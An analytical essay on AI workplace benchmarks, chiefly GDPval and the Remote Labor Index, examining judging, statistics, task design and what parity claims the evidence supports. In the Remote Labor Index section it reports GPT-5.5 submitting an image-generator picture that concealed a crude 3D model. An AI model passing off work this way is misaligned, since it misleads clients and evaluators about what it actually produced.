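probability of succeeding on all *k* attempts = *p*ᵏ

An agent that handles 97% of invoices correctly would process a batch of 20 without a mistake only about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰).

Attempts are not independent when they share a cause of success or failure. Two agents could both succeed in 90% of single attempts but differ over repeated ones. If the first has a 90% chance on every task, it succeeds four times in a row on about 66% of them. If the second always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, it succeeds four times in a row on 90% of them. When tasks vary in difficulty, evaluators have to run each one several times to estimate the agent's success rate *p*, calculate *p*ᵏ for *k* attempts, and then average the results across tasks.

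An employer can predict which tasks the second agent will fail and give those to a person. The first agent can fail on any task, so somebody has to check all its work, though running it again will often fix the problem.

Attempts can also affect one another. An agent that copies a wrong price into a spreadsheet may repeat it in the next ten documents, and an outage can ruin a day's work. Evaluators should then measure complete batches or working days, because multiplying the success rates of single steps can give an estimate that is much too high or much too low.

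Many published results come from one run per task. The workflow paper reports that its systems ran only once, so its intervals leave out variation between runs. Anyone who repeats a test also needs to treat five runs of one task as a cluster, just like nine judgements of one document.

People are inconsistent too. An accountant who answers an easy question correctly today might get it wrong tomorrow, and few people would answer 544 prompts without a mistake. A claim that an agent is as reliable as professionals therefore requires testing both repeatedly. To keep people from remembering their answers, evaluators could give them variants of the same task some weeks apart, and give the agent the same variants.

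## Judging a current claim about professional office work

Critics of Microsoft's tests asked who the people were, where the material came from and what the judges could see. Readers can ask the same questions about OpenAI's 84.9% on GDPval. GDPval is stronger on these points than Microsoft's tests were, but it covers less of office work than readers might assume from the score.

### How the test works

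The name refers to gross domestic product (GDP). Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, which include lawyers, nurses and private detectives, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Professionals in these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, based on work they had done. They had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, and OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten. At least three people reviewed each task, and its author revised it between reviews.

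OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the 2025 results come from this public set. The tasks take a professional 404 minutes on average, just under seven hours. The people who wrote the tasks estimated these times, though colleagues in the same occupation checked them. Half of the public tasks take five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours.

Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the finished deliverable a professional produced for it. The model gets the same request and files and produces its own deliverable. A judge from the same occupation then compares the two unlabeled deliverables. For the 2025 results, each model did every task three times, and three judges assessed each attempt.

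### A booking procedure for a golf club

In one published task, shown on Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster, the model acts as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club lets new and prospective members stay on the property before they have a house there. The concierge team needs a written procedure for booking these stays.

The request is for a PDF that sets out every step of a reservation, with screenshots. It should look professionally branded and work both in print and on screen. Two Word files come with the request, one with the detailed steps and the other with the screenshots.

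The model has to read both files, put each screenshot beside the right step and lay out the result as a PDF. A judge who has worked as a concierge then compares it with the professional's version. The judge might look for a missing step or a misplaced screenshot and consider whether a new colleague could follow the instructions, or might simply prefer the better-looking document.

This is a realistic request, and a club could use the result. But the hardest part for a newcomer would be finding out how the booking system works, and the Word file already explains that. The task also doesn't require anyone to test the finished procedure by making a booking. If the Word file left out a step, the model's PDF would probably leave it out too, and a judge who had never worked at this club might not notice.

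### From 47.6% to 84.9%

In September 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that leading models were approaching parity. That description was fair, since even counting ties as wins, the model lost more often than it won. OpenAI also deserves credit for publishing a result in which a competitor's model came first.

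Patwardhan and colleagues presented GDPval at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The paper still gave 47.6%, but the poster updated this to roughly 74% for the top model. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, February 2026) reported wins and ties separately for two of OpenAI's models. The last column counts each tie as half a win, which puts parity at 50%.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Ties as half a win |
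|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 14% | 26% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 21% | 29% | 60.5% |

The two models differ by three points in wins or ties (74% and 71%) but by ten points in wins alone. Both won clearly more often than they lost.

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It did not list wins and ties separately. If GPT-5.5 tied as often as the two models discussed earlier, it would score between 74% and 78% with ties counted as half a win. It very likely won more comparisons than it lost, because wins and losses would be equal only if about 70% of all comparisons were ties.

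Small differences between models mean less. If the test used 220 tasks with nine comparisons each, as in 2025, the margin of error on GPT-5.5's 84.9% would be roughly three to five points, depending on how closely judgements of the same task agree. The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, and the difference may be due to chance.

Professionals in the occupation concerned judged the 2025 results, but it is less clear who judged the later models. Epoch AI, which republishes scores from GDPval's public leaderboard, describes the scoring as blind comparison by experts. But Brand and Burnham point out that OpenAI hasn't stated how many judges it used after the original paper. Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA, in which Gemini 3 Pro compares models' work only with other models' work, so it can't show parity with people.

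The improvement probably extends beyond GDPval. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI's work on over 6,000 text-based job tasks, collecting more than 60,000 evaluations. They found that AI was mostly improving steadily across many tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps on a few.

### One professional per task

For each task, judges compare every model's work with the same single human deliverable. It apparently came from the person who wrote the request, which should help the human side, because that person knows best what the request means. But they were working for OpenAI, not for a client they could lose. OpenAI paid at least $40 an hour and occasionally offered bonuses for higher output, subject to quality checks.

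Experts in each occupation rated the public tasks 4.47 out of 5 for quality on average, and the lowest-rated task got 3.18. These ratings are reassuring, but they cover the whole task, not just the professional's deliverable. A weak deliverable would make all nine comparisons easy for the model to win.

It would help to know how often a second professional would have won or tied against the first. If the rate were 60%, that would be the score to expect from an ordinary colleague. A retest of Microsoft's translation system showed that the gap between two professionals can be large.

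Without such a comparison, readers can easily misinterpret the 84.9% as meaning that GPT-5.5 is better than 85% of professionals. A model that was always slightly better than the average professional and always worse than the best ones could get the same score, depending on who wrote the tasks.

The human work also dates from 2025 or earlier, while the models keep changing. If professionals now do better work because they use AI, comparing a new model with that older work would overstate how well the model does against professionals today.

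### Judges who disagree and may recognise the machine

OpenAI removed models' names from the files but didn't change the style. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person, and that Grok occasionally called itself Grok. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs also contained stray black squares. An experienced judge could probably learn to spot a model's work after a few tasks.

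Judges who recognize a model's work could bias the result in either direction. Those who worry about their jobs might mark down work they think came from a machine, in which case the models are better than their scores. Those who admire AI might do the opposite. OpenAI could test for this by showing some judges the work with the human and model labels swapped.

The expert judges' agreement of 71% comes from an unusual formula. A verdict counts as 1 if the judge prefers the model's work, 0 if they prefer the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts *H*₁ and *H*₂ on the same work,

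agreement = 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

Two judges score 1 if they make the same choice and 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie. If judges voted at random, choosing each side 40% of the time and a tie 20% of the time, their average agreement would be 52%, so 71% is only 19 points better than random voting.

The agreement rate also gets harder to interpret when one side usually wins. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, and two judges voting at random in that proportion, without ties, would agree 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models, which they attributed to those models' work being easier to tell from a professional's. That may be true, but part of the effect is that judges agree more often by chance when the results are lopsided.

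The same thing will happen with strong models. If a model wins 85% of comparisons, two graders voting at random in that proportion would agree about 75% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues consider Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, less suitable for verdicts that include ties. But weighted kappa is designed for ordered verdicts like these, and OpenAI should report it.

OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, that agrees with the experts 66% of the time. It gets the request, the files, both deliverables and a rubric. The grader agrees less with experts when it judges work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to evidence that models favour their own answers. It also can't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, in some cases because it has no internet access. OpenAI still recommends grading by human experts, and a company that wants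 to claim parity should follow that advice.

### Requests that explain everything

GDPval's requests state what the model should produce and usually where to find the information. Experts considered 89% of the public tasks well specified, with instructions about as clear as they would expect at work. But in many jobs, workers get their instructions over several conversations, and part of the work is finding out what the boss wants.

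Patwardhan and colleagues tested this with shorter requests, on average 42% as long as the originals. These requests left out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The researchers used an earlier version of the task set, so these results aren't directly comparable with the main scores.

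The experiment shows that GPT-5 depended on good instructions. It doesn't show how much more GPT-5 depended on them than a person would. Measuring that would require professionals to do the tasks from the same short requests, and some of them would have guessed wrong too. A professional at work could also ask a question, which neither version of GDPval allows.

More than half of the tasks involve research, and many rely on the live web. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks are set at a time now in the past. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier once those months are over. As more tasks become outdated, new models will gain an advantage unrelated to ability.

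OpenAI has also published the requests and reference files for the 220 tasks. A developer could train a model on these tasks, though this is less serious than a leak of the answers.

### Few tasks per occupation

An employer who sees 84.9% will naturally want to know how the model does in their own field. The public set can't tell them. With five tasks per occupation, a model might win three. The usual formula for a margin of error gives a range of 17% to 103% here, which is impossible. The Wilson interval works better for small samples:

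(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.6, *n* = 5 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 23% to 88%. The model could be much worse than professionals in this occupation or much better. Even if it won all five tasks, the lower bound would be 57%.

Using all 30 tasks for the occupation would help more than adding judges, but 18 wins out of 30 still gives an interval from 42% to 75%. Patwardhan and colleagues publish results by occupation, but readers should treat them as hints.

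The differences between file formats are based on larger groups. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4.1 win rates of 46% for PDFs, 45% for Excel and 48% for PowerPoint, but only 14% for plain text, where GPT-5 won 22% of the time.

Language models did worst on text, which seems odd. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the text tasks come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work, so the format may not be the cause. Or good layout may have impressed the judges of the other files, while the judges of plain text could assess only the content. Formatting matters in GDPval. The prompt that raised GPT-5's win rate by five points got rid of the black squares and cut the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86% to 64%.

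### How bad the losses were

GDPval went further than most evaluations in checking how bad a model's work is when it loses to a professional's. Other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, and their most common rating was acceptable but worse than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the second expert thought the model's work was better after all.

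GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons. If the sampled failures were typical, up to 18% of its deliverables were unfit for use and up to 2% were catastrophic. GPT-5.5 loses much less often, so with the same mix of failures, about 4% of its deliverables would be unfit for use and about 0.45% would be catastrophic. That estimate is unreliable, because a better model may make different mistakes.

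The check covered only work that had lost its comparison, so no second expert would have reviewed a polished report that won despite a dangerous error. No one rated the professionals' deliverables on the same scale, so we don't know whether people make catastrophic mistakes less often.

### What GDPval does better than the older tests

GDPval avoids several of the problems in Microsoft's translation test. Its judges work in the occupation they judge, and they see the whole deliverable along with the request and files. The tasks come from people who did such work, whereas half of Microsoft's Chinese sentences were translations from English. The human baseline is also stronger than the bulk transcription service in the speech test. Judges prefer the model's work by a wide margin, so the result doesn't depend on treating a failure to find a difference as parity.

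Microsoft made its claim easier to retest than OpenAI did, because it released the translations and scores that outsiders needed. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, OpenAI's release consists of requests, reference files and access to the automated grader. Repeating the comparison with stricter judges also requires the deliverables.

Patwardhan and colleagues call their test an initial cut of knowledge work, with only 30 tasks per occupation. They say that its precisely specified, one-shot tasks leave out the effort of working out what to do. They also write that the results "are not intended to inform or justify personnel decisions" such as hiring and firing, so employers who want to replace staff on the strength of the 84.9% are going against their advice.

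### The Remote Labor Index

A second test of paid digital work produced very different results. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from jobs that freelancers had completed for clients on the website Upwork. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects from 23 kinds of work, and the freelancers spent more than 6,000 hours on them in total. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* adds that the projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000, or $600 each on average.

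Each project consists of the client's brief, any input files and the freelancer's finished work. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and realistic images of it in two colours of gold. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover. The average project took 29 hours, but 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) gives a median of 11.5 hours, so a few very long projects raise the average.

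Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's from the point of view of a reasonable client. The agent succeeds if its work is at least as good, and its automation rate is how often it succeeds. In the original study, three evaluators judged each result.

*Remote Labor Index* presented the first results in October 2025, and they were close to zero. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* lists 2.5% for the best agent, Manus, 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. These percentages correspond to six, five and four projects out of 240.

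The latest results are much higher. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. News reports in July 2026 gave 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects evaluated before US export controls interrupted the work. The newer figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes in all 240 projects, which suggests that the evaluators finished the rest. With the margin of error, it could be anywhere from about 12% to 21%.

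More favourable test conditions may explain part of the rise. In the first round, agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. In the latest round, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised drafts and sent them back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other two had $50.

Even with this help, Fable 5 failed on about five out of six projects. If it used its whole budget each time, each accepted project would cost about $950, more than the average freelancer's fee. The client would also have to check every result to find the good ones.

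### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval but 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% and 6.3%. A difference in scoring rules can't explain the gap between the two tests, because both count how often judges rate the model's work at least as good as a professional's.

Project length probably isn't the main explanation, even though the freelance jobs take about four times as long on average. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of up to two hours and worse as tasks got longer. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents were about as successful on its long projects as on its short ones, or slightly more so.

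The kind of output is a better explanation. The Remote Labor Index includes only work that evaluators can see or hear, so it has a lot of 3D models, animation and architecture, while GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. Language models can write a memo directly, but to build a 3D model they have to operate complicated software. Some standard programs don't run on the Linux computers the agents used.

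Differences in judging could also matter, because most people would notice that an animated figure moves strangely but could easily miss a wrong number in a spreadsheet. If GDPval's judges overlook such errors, its scores are too high. But flaws in visual work can be hidden too. GPT-5.5 once delivered an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model of a redesigned bathroom. It had made the picture with an image generator, and only someone who opened the model could tell that the model was crude and misshapen.

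An automated judge overrated work of this kind. The Center for AI Safety had tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models, but it gave GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 rates of 17.9% and 18.8%, two to three times the rates from human evaluators. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Automated judges may therefore be good enough to track progress, but a parity claim requires an accurate rate.

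Researchers could find out which explanation matters most by comparing the two tests on similar work. The Remote Labor Index includes some data analysis, and GDPval includes some video editing. If agents did equally well on data analysis in both tests, the different mix of work would explain most of the gap. For now, the two results are compatible, because GDPval covers mainly documents, which models handle well, while the Remote Labor Index covers mainly design and multimedia, which they still handle poorly.

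### Messier files

A third test shows that GDPval's scores may be too high even for ordinary office work. APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of work in banking, consulting and law, has 480 tasks that take an expert about two hours on average, much less time than GDPval's tasks do. But the agent has to find what it needs among duplicate files, half-finished documents and material from unrelated projects.

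In one task, the agent has to decide whether information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. The folders also contain files about another client and privacy laws from outside Europe. A language model then checks the answer against a rubric of facts.

In February 2026, the best model scored 30% on APEX-Agents, according to Brand and Burnham, while the best score on GDPval was 74%. The two scores measure different things, because APEX-Agents doesn't compare the agent's work with a person's. Its tasks were also revised to make them harder for models, and an awkward set of 79 tools may have lowered the agents' scores. Still, the low score on APEX-Agents, whose tasks are shorter than GDPval's, suggests that GDPval's tidy attachments make the work considerably easier.

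### From tasks to jobs

GDPval spans 44 occupations, but its public tasks involve only 208 (14%) of the 1,470 occupational tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted in the US labour department's database. They cover a larger share of the database's general work activities, 26 of 41, because each activity is a much broader category.

GDPval also omits some of the work that helped occupations qualify as "digital". OpenAI had GPT-4o classify each occupation's duties as digital or physical, and kept occupations in which at least 60% of the work was digital. For rental clerks, GPT-4o counted answering the telephone, explaining fees and advising customers as digital. These duties helped the occupation qualify, but GDPval leaves out work that depends on communication between people. The same method classified 81% of registered nurses' work as digital, which seems implausibly high.

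A high score on the tasks that remain can still save an employer a lot of time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the saving when a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × professional's time

Here *w* is the model's win rate, which was 39% for GPT-5. The professional took 404 minutes to do the work, the model took less than five, and reviewing the model's output took 109. The total comes to about 360 minutes, so using the model was only 1.12 times as fast as working without it. Axios had reported that models were roughly a hundred times faster, which is true only if nobody checks their work.

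With a rate of 85% and the same review time, the total falls to about 174 minutes, and the professional works 2.3 times as fast. This rough estimate leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes and assumes that the reviewer catches every bad deliverable. It also assumes that the professional redoes everything that loses, though much of that work was acceptable. But it shows why GDPval scores matter even if no model can replace a whole worker. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to lead people to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

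Evidence from actual workplaces is still thin. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compares gains on GDPval with business use of the company's models. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval also tended to increase their use of advanced models faster. The correlation was 0.34 across 19 departments. With so small a sample, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7, so there may be no link. Greater use also doesn't prove that the work was good.

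Hong and colleagues' test of Epoch AI's own work is still the closest thing to a test of a whole workplace. The two models that averaged 65% on it, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had the advantage of being newer than GPT-5.5, which achieved the 84.9%.

OpenAI can fairly claim parity with experienced professionals on GDPval's tasks, but not in their occupations. The strongest claim its evidence supports is that when a request for a digital document or file contains everything needed to complete it, judges rate GPT-5.5's work as good as or better than one experienced professional's about 85% of the time.
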